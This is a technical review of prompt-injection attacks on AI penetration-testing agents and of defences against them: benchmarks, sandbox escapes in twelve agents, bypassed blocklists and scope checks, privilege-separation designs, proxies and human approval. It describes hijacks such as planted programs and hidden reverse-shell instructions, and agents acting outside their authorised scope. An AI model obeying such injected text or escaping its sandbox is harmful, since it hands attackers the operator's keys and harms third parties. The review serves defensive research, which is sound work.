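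Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, more than twice the rate for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, yet GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. It often carried out the injected instruction as one more step in that task, so an operator who judged the agent by its final report would not have noticed the hijack. The models also did not seem more resistant when the task concerned security. On two such tasks, attacks succeeded 49.1% and 36.5% of the time.

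Nguyen and colleagues compared defences on five models, using a harder subset of attacks and tasks. Without protection, 58.2% of attacks succeeded. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two classifiers designed to check chatbot conversations, reduced the success rate to about 44%. Rewording the outside text reduced it to about 42% but made two of the models easier to hijack. Putting labelled markers around each piece of outside text reduced it to about 26%, and written warnings worked best, reducing it to 14.3%.

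Warnings worked well in INFUSE, but in "Cloak, Honey, Trap", by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, standing instructions about the traps made PentestGPT reject 94% of clean inputs. The results probably differ because INFUSE hid commands unrelated to the task, which an agent can ignore while still reading the rest of the file. "Cloak, Honey, Trap" hid false clues, and an agent told to avoid those has to doubt every clue. A hostile target can use either method, so warnings may work less well in practice than they did in INFUSE.

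The effect of warnings on task completion also varied between models. Warnings raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's completion rate by 42.4 percentage points, presumably because attacks no longer distracted it, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9. INFUSE used attacks written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker got past the written rules tested by Deep and colleagues after 49 rounds.

The software around the model also affected whether attacks succeeded. The researchers took 456 attacks that had worked in the simple shell-only agent and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex, using the same models. Only 102 worked again. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because some of the original successes will have been luck. Still, an operator can't assume that a model's score in one agent applies to another.

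### How well current models resist

The developers of the strongest models report much lower rates than these. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic states that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic also reports in the card that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

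Each scenario allowed 200 attempts, and Digital Applied's summary doesn't make clear whether 0.41% is the share of attempts or of scenarios that succeeded. If it is the share of attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, rather than 0.41%.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next version's system card, describes a further improvement in resistance to indirect injection. It also notes that Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak at questioning claims of authorisation it can't verify, which is a problem for a security agent.

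OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The attacking model and several defending models learn at the same time. In each round, the attacker edits one tool response or a few files that the defender will read. The attacker is rewarded if the defender obeys the injected instructions, and the defender is rewarded for resisting them and finishing its task. OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model yet, but the paper states that robustness "remains far from solved".

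A target's owner has more power than this attacker did, and can back up a false claim on a web page with a fake log and a fake error message. A model trained to resist one bad response among many genuine ones may do worse when all the responses support the same lie.

The most detailed figures come from Google. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran 16 attacking agents on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and had 320 attempts in total. They had to make the model call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request.

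| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attackers in this table all ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the study. Weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against Argon within 150 attempts, so a developer who had tested only with those would have thought it nearly immune. As an attacker, Argon was better than the weaker models at rewording an injection to avoid suspicion and at making the unwanted tool call look like a step the user's task required. The notes that hijacked CAI and the congratulations used by Mantis also made the unwanted action look like part of the task.

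Google switched off the separate filters that normally protect Gemini, so the deployed product should do better than the table suggests. The study is still more relevant to security agents than most, because the unwanted tool calls were harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure. The researchers chose them to measure whether a model follows the right person's instructions, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. Most benchmarks use plainly harmful goals, which a model may refuse because they look harmful. A penetration-testing agent can't rely on refusing whatever looks harmful, since its ordinary work does too.

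Kurakin and colleagues also report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of attacks taken from Gray Swan's public contest. Those attacks had worked on other models, and nobody had adapted them to these ones. Argon eventually lost 34% of scenarios. The difference between the two rates is similar to the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks on filters.

An attacker who owns a target usually gets only one or a few chances to hijack a given agent, but can practise on the same model, which anyone can rent, and then deploy the injection that worked. This is much easier against operators who use the open models, on which attacks succeeded in nearly every scenario. ARTEX, which criminals use, ran on a DeepSeek model in the tests of planted traps, and CAI and other open-source agents can also run on such models.

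None of these developers has published injection results for a penetration-testing agent. The closest test is Friendly Fire, in which a false description in a library's documentation got Opus 4.8 to run a hostile program. The model's failure rate in Anthropic's adaptive coding test had been about 2%.

### Whether more attack training can make an agent easier to hijack

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks became easier to hijack. The report was based on *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect successful injections against small models, and trained a separate copy of each model on each tool's collection.

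PISmith found 7,132 working attacks against Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on each collection, then tested both models with three new attacks on 40 tasks. The most successful of the three hijacked the PISmith-trained model 47.5% of the time and the RL-Hammer-trained model 27.5% of the time. Training on the larger collection also produced the more vulnerable agent in two of the other three comparisons.

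The study compares two trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that attack training made an agent worse than before. According to Zorz, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so both trained versions had probably improved.

The evidence that the larger collection did harm is also weak. The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is a difference of 19 tasks to 11, which could be due to chance. In the other three comparisons, the agents differed by one or two tasks out of 40. It is safer to conclude that the 2,850 extra attacks brought no visible benefit.

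He, Wang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this happened because the tools kept finding the same trick. Once a tool learns that a trick works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it earns rewards by rewording it. Both tools are supposed to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's creators found that it could satisfy the measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

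To test the explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the trick behind each attack, and grouped the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. They then checked how well each tool's list accounted for a set of unseen attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.2 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for a successful attack that doesn't fit its current list, and its score reached about 0.6.

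Fixed attacks succeeded against agents trained with PIPETTE less than half a percent of the time on average. When an attacker model rewrote the attacks over about 250 attempts, at most 10% succeeded. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more clean tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%. Ordinary training had often reduced the number of clean tasks a model completed, and one method cut Llama 3.1 8B's share from 40% to about 15%. The attacker model used to test PIPETTE was small, with four billion parameters, and Google's results show how much a stronger attacker can change the outcome.

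Varied training examples would matter even more for a security agent. The examples in these studies come from office tasks, banking and similar work, where an instruction in a document is usually out of place. Training only on those gives an agent little exposure to attacks like the one that hijacked CAI, in which the hostile text looks like the vulnerability the agent was sent to find.

### The argument from attention

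The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token, so text from a hostile server can influence the model as strongly as the operator's instructions. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning therefore conclude that prompt injection is "a core limitation of the transformer architecture", the design behind current language models, rather than a patchable bug.

The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. If the developer marks outside text in a way that the model can detect, the numbers that represent a token can also carry information about where it came from. Suppose training teaches the model to lower the score of every marked token by an amount $c$. The token's weight relative to unmarked tokens then shrinks by a constant factor, because

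$$e^{s-c} = e^{-c}\,e^{s}.$$

With $c = 10$, a marked token counts about 22,000 times less than it otherwise would.

However, the weight never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. A model might also fail to reduce the weight of text unlike anything it saw in training, or an attacker might find a way to make marked text look unmarked. Correct code in CAI's SSH tool therefore provides a guarantee that training does not.

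Reducing attention to everything from the target would not be a good defence, because the agent has to read the target's replies closely to find open ports and version numbers. A model can also attend to a command without obeying it, as it must when it reports that a page contains a suspicious command. The attention formula describes how information moves between tokens, but whether the model runs the command depends on everything it has learned to do with that information.

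The measurements also count against the conclusion that the flaw is incurable. Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3 both use attention, yet under the same attack Argon resisted 66% of scenarios and Kimi K3 resisted 1%. If attention made the flaw incurable in practice, training should not be able to produce such a difference. However, no model in that study resisted every scenario, and Argon looked almost perfect until it faced an attacker as capable as itself. The evidence so far suggests that training can greatly reduce the weakness, but nobody has shown how to remove it.

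Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning add that their attacks worked in many encodings, which they take as proof that filtering can't remove the vulnerability. But their own guardrails stopped all 140 attempts. A filter can block a particular hijack even if the model remains just as vulnerable. Their advice not to use these agents in hostile environments without further defences doesn't depend on the flaw being impossible to fix.

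A resistant model may not be enough for penetration testing, because even a model that obeyed only its operator could still act on planted misinformation. A false note about a vulnerability can be worded exactly like a true one. To tell them apart, the agent would need evidence that the target's owner does not control, and during a test almost all of its evidence comes from the target.

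## Sandboxes and privilege separation

Filters and training can't guarantee that a security agent will ignore hostile text, so an operator can instead prepare for an eventual hijacking by limiting what the hijacker can do. A sandbox runs the agent's commands in a restricted environment, usually a container. Privilege separation splits the agent so that the part that reads the target's replies can't do harm.

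### What a sandbox protects

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries around a sandbox. The host boundary protects the operator's files and programs. The network boundary protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects other people from attacks launched from the sandbox.

The open-source agent Artemis shows that a sandbox can hold while privilege separation fails. When Pasquini and colleagues got their own commands running in its container, they found no reliable way to escape to the host, so they could not reach the operator's files. But they could read the keys to the operator's model account, and the container could contact other machines on the internet. An attacker could have copied the keys and used the container to attack a third party, who would have traced the attack to the operator. In a commissioned test, the container might also hold the client's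 passwords and the findings so far. Isolating the container more strongly from the host would not stop an attacker from stealing these secrets or attacking other machines.

Many people who run agents have neither boundary. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the respondents who used AI coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited the 80 respondents mainly through his own contacts and university. Professional testers may be more careful.

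### Twelve agents and 180 attacks

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, published in June 2026, Pasquini and colleagues tested whether these boundaries hold in 12 popular security agents: AIRecon, Artemis, CAI, DarkMoon, METATRON, nebula, PentAGI, PentestAgent, PentestGPT, RedAmon, STRIX and xalgorix. To favour the agents, they switched on every optional sandbox and filter, replaced default passwords, and assumed that the operator wipes the container after each test, a step that few of the projects enforce or even suggest.

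The attacker controlled only the target, and planted a program there that the agent would have reason to run. In one version, the target was a developer's web server with an open folder. The folder contained encrypted password files, the only program that could open them, some documentation, and a log that seemed to leak the master password by accident. The program did decrypt the files. It contained no hostile code, only a common programming error, so an agent that inspected it first would find at worst a bug. The attacker had prepared one of the password files to exploit that error when the program opened it.

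To test this at scale, the researchers rebuilt ten of the agents in a common framework, using each agent's own standing instructions and main tools. They left out Artemis and nebula, which they couldn't reproduce faithfully. Each agent ran once with each of six models against each of three targets, making 180 runs of up to 70 turns. The planted program ran in 176 of them (97.8%), even though the agents' instructions warned that the environment was untrusted. In the other four, three with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with GPT-5.5, the model refused to start the penetration test.

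The rebuilt agents lacked some of the original software, so the 97.8% mainly measures the models' judgement. The targets also seem to have offered little besides the bait, whereas a real server would give the agent other leads. But an attacker who wants control of the operator's machine needs the agent to run the program only once. Keeping an agent away from a real target is harder, which may be why the fixed traps that Wang and colleagues tested did so badly. All of the researchers work for Cracken, which sells its own AI security-testing platform and so has an interest in showing that other tools are unsafe. They did publish the exact version of each agent they examined, so its developers can check the findings.

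### From the container to the host

Pasquini and colleagues also examined what an attacker could do after compromising the part of each agent that runs commands. They report reaching the host in some form with 10 of the 12 agents. Three of those 10 have no sandbox, and the other seven have sandboxes that failed to contain the attacker. The sandboxes of the remaining two agents held.

Five of the seven failures let the attacker run any command on the host. RedAmon's gave access only to the host's network. PentestGPT is a doubtful case because the paper's summary table lists its host as compromised, but the detailed list of escapes omits it, as does, apparently, the paper's count of eight hosts on which the researchers could run any command. The researchers found no reliable way out of the Artemis and STRIX sandboxes.

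| Class of weakness | Agents | Why the host is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | METATRON, nebula, xalgorix | The agent's commands already run on the host |
| Container with almost all of the host's privileges | CAI | Little separates the container from the host except its name |
| Control of the container system exposed to the agent | DarkMoon, PentAGI | The container system itself has full power over the host |
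| Control interface that asks for no login | AIRecon, RedAmon (in part) | Anyone inside the sandbox can give orders to the controlling software |
| Writable folder shared with the controlling software | PentestAgent | The controlling software later acts on settings the attacker has changed |

Some agents had several of these weaknesses. AIRecon's container, for example, shared the host's network, which let it reach the control interface. One of the functions behind that interface ran code directly on the host.

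Some of the extra privileges had a legitimate purpose. A scanner has to build unusual network packets to identify a machine's operating system, and an ordinary container is not allowed to build them. Developers therefore gave their containers additional rights, often far more than the scanner needed. Every agent tested also ran commands with administrator rights inside its container.

Containers are also weak because they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A single kernel flaw can be enough for an escape, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026). The paper recommends gVisor, which places a second layer of software between the container and the kernel, or Kata Containers, which gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

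However, none of the escapes that Pasquini and colleagues describe in detail needed a kernel flaw. A virtual machine would probably have contained an escape from CAI's over-privileged container. It would not have helped AIRecon, whose controlling software accepted commands over the network, or PentestAgent, whose controlling software relied on a folder that the sandbox could change. Moving such an agent into a virtual machine gains little if the same connections remain.

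An attacker may not need to find a way out of the sandbox, because the hijacked agent might find one itself. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including a benchmark in which capable models could find and exploit weaknesses deliberately built into containers. A penetration-testing agent is a capable model that also has a full set of attack tools.

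Wiping the container after each test did not reliably remove the attacker. In 10 of the 12 agents, an attacker could change a file or program that survives the wipe and runs again at the next start. PentestGPT, for instance, keeps its settings in the same persistent storage as its login tokens, and the commands it runs can change those settings.

### Why the built-in rules did not help

Seven of the 12 agents had rules limiting what they could do, such as lists of forbidden commands or checks that a target was within the agreed scope. Pasquini and colleagues got around all of them. RedAmon, for example, checks the model's proposed tool calls against a list of about 150 sensitive domains, including government sites and banks, that its agent must not touch. An attacker with a shell in the container doesn't go through the model, so RedAmon never checks the attacker's commands, and the operator's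 screen shows nothing unusual.

The lists of forbidden commands were weak even against the model's own commands, because an equivalent command in a slightly different form often passed. This problem extends beyond security agents. Rashidi describes a study that collected 1,709 such lists from public code and looked for ways around them. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed.

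### PentAGI's published flaws

A sandbox flaw in PentAGI was added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities on 3 August 2026 as CVE-2026-18593. *CVE-2026-18593* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, places the flaw in the file of standing instructions for PentAGI's penetration-testing agent. Attackers can exploit it remotely in versions up to 2.1.0, though with difficulty, and a working exploit is public. The developers did not respond to the person who reported the flaw.

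INCIBE scores the flaw 2.9 out of 10 (low) on the current version of the severity scale and 5.6 (medium) on the previous version. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18593* (2026) lists the same flaw as 6.3 (medium) on the current version, so the "low" label is uncertain. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026) describes another sandbox flaw in PentAGI, published a month earlier and rated 5.3. That flaw is in the code that communicates with the container system, and the developers had not yet accepted a proposed fix when the entry appeared.

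These scores are a poor guide to how safe PentAGI's sandbox is, because each one rates a single flaw. The weakness that Pasquini and colleagues used requires no difficult exploit. PentAGI's example settings give the agent's main container control of the container system, so an installation that follows the quick-start guide leaves an open route to the host. An operator who fixed both catalogued flaws but kept that setting would still be exposed.

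### A design that treats the agent as hostile

Pasquini and colleagues propose a design that assumes the attacker controls the worker, the part that runs commands, from the start, because they don't expect anyone to stop agents from being fooled. The rest of the system has to withstand an attack from the worker.

The worker runs in a container with minimal privileges and no secrets. The controlling software runs on a separate network and shares no folders with the worker. Only two channels connect them. The controlling software uses one to send commands and receive their output, which it must treat as untrusted input. The other transfers files, one at a time, into an isolated folder where a person or a scanner can check them. This also protects the operator, who might otherwise open a malicious file along with the report.

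The controlling software itself should run as few tools as possible, because a fooled model can misuse them. Even a function that saves reports could overwrite a system file if it accepted any filename the model supplied.

The researchers suggest running tools that need extra privileges in separate containers that accept only a narrow set of requests. The model could have the port scanner scan certain addresses and could set the common options, but it could not use the option that runs scripts. An attacker in the ordinary worker would then have no privileges to abuse, and one who influenced the scanner could do little except scan.

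In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) describe a working agent with part of this design. Cochise runs on a different machine from the one that executes its commands, and connects to that machine over SSH. The commands can't alter the agent's code, settings or logs, and an intruder on the target network has no easy path back to the agent. Despite this separation, Cochise took over all three parts of a practice company network in three of five runs with both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. However, Happe and Cito treated the machine that runs the commands as trusted and did not try to hijack the agent.

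Pasquini and colleagues don't report an attack on their own design either. The design is a sensible response to the failures they found, but a real implementation would have its own mistakes. They also name two problems that the design doesn't solve. An attacker keeps control of the worker until the operator wipes it, and false information that the agent saves in long-term memory can influence later tests. They advise carrying as little memory as possible from one test to the next.

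Operators have little evidence for choosing between isolation designs and rules about permitted actions. Rashidi's review suggests this is because researchers test each against attackers but almost never compare the two on the same benchmark.

### How privilege separation works

A sandbox limits the damage after a hijack, while privilege separation is meant to stop hostile text from choosing the agent's actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that the idea comes from operating systems, where a program that handles untrusted data is split into two processes. The parent process holds the dangerous privileges. The child process handles the untrusted data and can request only a few specific operations from the parent, so an attacker who takes over the child gains little.

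Most agents have no such division. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch et al., 2026) examined four general assistants related to OpenClaw, a popular agent that works with its user's files and accounts. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. They also enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the part that processes input, so no component with higher privileges could overrule that part.

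Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, write an ordinary agent's next action as $A_t = \pi(T, U, I_t)$, where $T$ is trusted material such as the user's request, $U$ is untrusted material and $I_t$ is the record of what the agent has done so far. Under strict separation, the model that chooses actions sees no untrusted material at all:

$$A_t = \pi_p(T, \varnothing, I_t).$$

A second model reads $U$ but has no tools.

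CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the latest bill from their landlord. A planning model sees only that request. It writes a short program that finds the landlord's latest email, extracts the amount due and pays it into the account already on file. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program line by line. To extract the amount, the interpreter passes the email to a second, quarantined model, which returns the figure.

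The interpreter then stores the amount with a tag that records where it came from, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). Before it makes the payment, it checks the tags against a written policy, which might require the user's approval for any amount taken from an email. If the email also contains an instruction to send the landlord's reference letter to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the planning model never reads the email and the quarantined model can't add a line to the program. The design prevents injected actions but not false data, such as a false amount in the email.

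### Results on general agents

Hu and colleagues tested several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks and with GPT-5.2 on coding tasks. In the coding tasks, the attacker's instruction was in the report of the bug that the agent had to fix.

| Design | Tasks | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Office | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | Office | 30.9% | 0% |
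| Twin Agent | Office | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| No defence | Coding | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strict separation | Coding | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | Coding | 62.5% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but halved the number of completed tasks. A small part of the loss arose because the researchers allowed the planner three attempts at a task instead of the usual ten, which lowered completion from about 35%. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% from the original work, so the loss probably depends heavily on the model. They also estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of calls.

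A result of zero is normally less trustworthy when the attacks were fixed in advance, as they were in the table. CaMeL's zero is more reliable than a filter's because CaMeL doesn't have to recognise the attack. It keeps the email from the planning model, however the attacker words it.

Twin Agent, the researchers' own design, gives up some of that certainty to be more useful. One model reads the untrusted material and sends short hints (at most 100 characters in the coding tasks) to a second model, which acts. A detector checks each hint. The researchers reason that injections that fool current models tend to be long, while a useful hint can be short.

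Attacks designed with knowledge of how Twin Agent works took over the reading model every time, and the acting model carried out the attack in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). Rerunning those 11 tasks five times each produced no further successes, so luck played a part, but an attacker who can try often enough can still succeed. Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

Limiting which tools an agent can use has produced similar results. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an agent running on a small, highly secure operating system whose kernel gives the agent only the functions it needs for its current task. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 6–7% of the time, compared with 46–49% without the restriction. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 323 times less often when one agent did the reading and another had the dangerous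 tools, and that requiring the reader to reply in a fixed format reduced successes to zero. But 63.7% of the injections still reached the reader's summaries. They had no effect in that experiment, though better-written ones might have worked.

### Whether it suits penetration testing

Almost everything a penetration-testing agent needs to know is in $U$. Before the first scan, a planner knows only an address and a goal. It can't write a program to exploit a service before it knows which services exist, and each later step depends on what the previous one revealed.

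A plan that covers every possibility in advance can become very large. If each of ten steps could turn out in five ways that call for different actions, a complete plan would have up to $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, different endings. Real plans can merge many of these, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, where every screen affects the next action. The planner wrote in advance what to do if a window failed to open or a cookie notice appeared. Its plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

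With strong models, this version kept at most 57% of an ordinary agent's performance. It succeeded as often as it did because computer screens are fairly predictable and most web pages present the same few obstacles. Penetration tests also have routines, such as scanning before exploiting, but their valuable findings are often unexpected.

The same researchers found that an attack they call branch steering still works despite the separation. The attacker can't add an action to the plan but can mislead the model that reads the screen, so that the interpreter takes a harmful branch already in the plan. In one test, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement led the agent to a hostile site. A plan for a penetration test would have to include branches such as "if there is a password, try it" and "if there is a program that opens the file, run it". The planted program in *Red-Teaming the Agentic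 Red-Team* would match the second branch exactly.

CaMeL's policies would also be hard to write for a security agent. An office assistant can reasonably refuse to send money to an account number that came from an email. But a penetration test depends on ports, usernames and version numbers that come from the target, so a policy that blocked untrusted values would stop the test, and one that allowed them all would offer no protection. A general-purpose shell makes this worse, because it is hard to determine in advance what a shell command will do. For the same reason, limiting the agent to the functions its task requires helps little when the shell is one of them.

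The tags might be more useful than the plan, because they can support rules that don't require anyone to predict the course of the test. If the system recorded where each value came from, ordinary software could enforce a rule that the client's password goes only to the client's login address, or that a password found on the target never leaves the systems in scope.

Twin Agent looks like a better fit because it decides one step at a time, but its success on coding tasks doesn't carry over directly. In those tests, only the bug report was untrusted, and the acting model saw the output of every command it ran. In a penetration test, that output is the main thing to distrust. The office tasks are a closer comparison because all tool output was untrusted. Twin Agent did well on them overall but completed only 66.7% of the Slack tasks, down from 90.5%. Short hints also give little protection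 from planted misinformation. A message saying that the site's own decryption program opens the password files fits within 100 characters and contains nothing a detector would flag as an injection.

Several security agents separate planning from execution, but they do so to keep contexts short. In Cochise, a planner assigns tasks to short-lived executors, which run the commands, read the output and return a summary. He and colleagues' survey describes a similar design in D-CIPHER, an agent for hacking competitions, which limits each executor to its five most recent messages. Neither design separates privileges, because the executor that reads the hostile text also has shell access.

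Other designs come closer to privilege separation. He and colleagues also describe STRIATUM-CTF, which checks each proposed action against a fixed set of permitted commands. In Incalmo, separate services handle planning, the model of the network and the possible attack paths. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath expect this separation to reduce direct prompt attacks, although an attacker could still corrupt the shared model of the network. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) uses fixed checks on evidence to stop a hostile target from getting a fabricated vulnerability into the report, but the target can still influence what the agent does before those checks run.

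Nobody seems to have published a trial of an attempt to hijack a penetration-testing agent protected by CaMeL, Twin Agent or a similar design. The results above come from assistants and coding agents, and the comparison with Cochise and the others is based on how those systems work, not on attack tests. An operator can use separation to protect particular things, such as the client's password, but has no evidence that it would keep the whole test under the operator's control.

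### Limits on outgoing traffic

A hijacked worker is much less useful to an attacker if it can contact only a few addresses. Pasquini and colleagues would route all of its traffic through a proxy, a separate program that forwards permitted connections and blocks the rest. The proxy has to run outside the worker, with its list of permitted addresses stored where the worker can't change it. RedAmon's list failed because the software applied it to the model's proposals, whereas a proxy applies its list to the traffic itself, whether the model or an intruder typed the command.

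The proxy also protects people who have nothing to do with the test. *ScopeJudge* (2026) points out that when a security agent goes outside its authorised scope, any harm falls on a third party. This can happen without an attacker. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents, none of them a prompt injection, in which its models broke into real systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet.

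The limits can't cover the target, because an agent that can't reach the target can't test it.

| Address | Does the test need it? | What a hijacker can do with a proxy in place |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own server elsewhere | No | Nothing, because the proxy blocks it |
| An unrelated victim | No | Nothing, because the proxy blocks it |
| A public site for tools or code | Sometimes | Send data out through it, if the site accepts uploads |
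| Other systems in scope | Yes | Attack them from the tester's position |
| The target | Yes | Receive data and control the worker |

A proxy that only allows connections to the target would not have stopped CAI's keys from leaking, because they were sent to the target. It would also let through a reverse shell to the target. The proxy could allow only certain kinds of connection, but a port scan has to try many kinds, and an attacker who controls the target can make it accept any kind the proxy still allows. Blocking suspicious content is no more promising, because a tester's normal traffic is full of attack code.

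The limits work much better against a stranger who has planted text on a public page. A stranger usually doesn't control the target's server, so stolen data has to go to another address, which the proxy can block. The limits help less against an intruder who already controls one of the client's machines, because the test may give the agent access to parts of the client's network that the intruder hasn't yet reached, and the proxy will allow traffic to all of them.

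An operator could reduce that risk by using a fresh worker for each machine and allowing it to contact only that machine. This works for testing separate websites, but not for testing whether an intruder could move from one machine to the next, because the agent then has to make the same moves.

Public sites are easier to deal with, because the operator can install the necessary tools beforehand and let the controlling software fetch anything else. The worker doesn't need to contact the model's provider either. In Cochise, only the machine that runs the agent has to be online, and the target network can stay disconnected from the internet. A tool that permits email or uploads can also be used to steal data, and as Tallam and Miller observe, a sandbox can't distinguish a legitimate message from one that an injected instruction produced.

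Since the connection to the target has to stay open, the operator's best protection is to keep little in the worker that is worth stealing. If the worker holds no keys and no records from other clients, a hostile target can steal mainly what the agent has learned in the current test. When the test covers a single website, the site's owner already knows most of that. When it covers a whole company, the stolen data may include passwords from machines that the intruder had not yet entered, and the client would have to change them before the test ended.

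## Human approval of the agent's actions

An operator can also have a person check the agent's commands before they run. A reviewer who recognises a hostile command could stop a hijack before it does any harm.

In the strictest arrangement, used with the original PentestGPT, the operator entered every command the model proposed. A looser one lets the agent run commands itself, but only after a person has approved each one. A third requires approval only for commands the software flags as risky. In the loosest, the agent runs everything without approval and the operator can only interrupt it, as CAI's users can with a keystroke.

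Interrupting the agent is a weak defence against a hijack. CAI was ready to open a reverse shell less than 20 seconds after it first contacted a hostile server, so an operator would have had to be watching and react almost at once. A reviewer also has to catch the first hostile command, because an attacker who already has a shell can run commands without triggering approval requests.

### Which agents ask

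In their September 2026 survey, Rahul Dev T Y and Nath list five of nine single-agent systems as having human oversight: PentestGPT, PenHeal, CHECKMATE, Cochise and RefPentester. The other four, ARACNE, AutoAttacker, HackSynth and HackingBuddyGPT, have none. Among the multi-agent systems, AutoPentest and BreachSeek have partial oversight. They don't specify which form of approval each system uses, and their entry for PentestGPT describes the older, supervised version.

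Pasquini and colleagues examined 12 popular agents and found no approval step in 11 of them, including the current PentestGPT, and an optional one in RedAmon. They list CAI as having none, but published advisories describe one, so whether CAI has an approval step may depend on the version or settings.

### What a reviewer needs to see

To catch a hijack, a reviewer needs to see the full command, know where the agent got the idea for it, and have enough time to think. The full command matters because a tester's reverse shell and an attacker's can differ only in which machine connects to which. An approval prompt that shows only a summary, such as "open a remote session", would hide that difference.

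Even the full command may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans and rebuilds a software project. The cleanup instructions are in a separate file, so the same command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. Friendly Fire exploited a similar weakness, since the command to run a project's "security check" did not show what the check contained.

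The Caper system first runs each command in a sandbox with the network switched off. It then lists the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it tried to make. A language model reads the list and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When a harmless-looking tool concealed the harm, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

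A human reviewer could use the same list. Pasquini and colleagues planted a password program that secretly gave them control, and a note that the program had tried to contact another machine would have been a strong warning. But Caper can undo only what happens inside its sandbox. A scan or an exploit acts on the target, so it can't be tried first with the network off. The method therefore suits downloaded programs better than scans and exploits.

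The source of a command is often the most suspicious thing about it. CAI got its reverse-shell command by decoding a note on the target's own web page, and a reviewer who saw only the command would not have known that. The software could show the reviewer the passage that led to each command. It would have to make invisible characters visible, because Mantis hides its instructions from anyone watching a terminal while leaving them readable to the model.

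Showing the source also carries a risk, because the target's text can mislead a reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer for coding agents that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the text the tools return. An attacker's text therefore can't mislead it directly, but without that text the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent found a value or made it up.

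Even a person who sees everything might approve a hostile command because it looks like good testing. The clues around the planted password program made running it "the obvious next action", and the program contained no malicious code for a human tester to find. Pasquini and colleagues tested only models, so nobody knows how many human testers would have approved running it.

### Approval by command name

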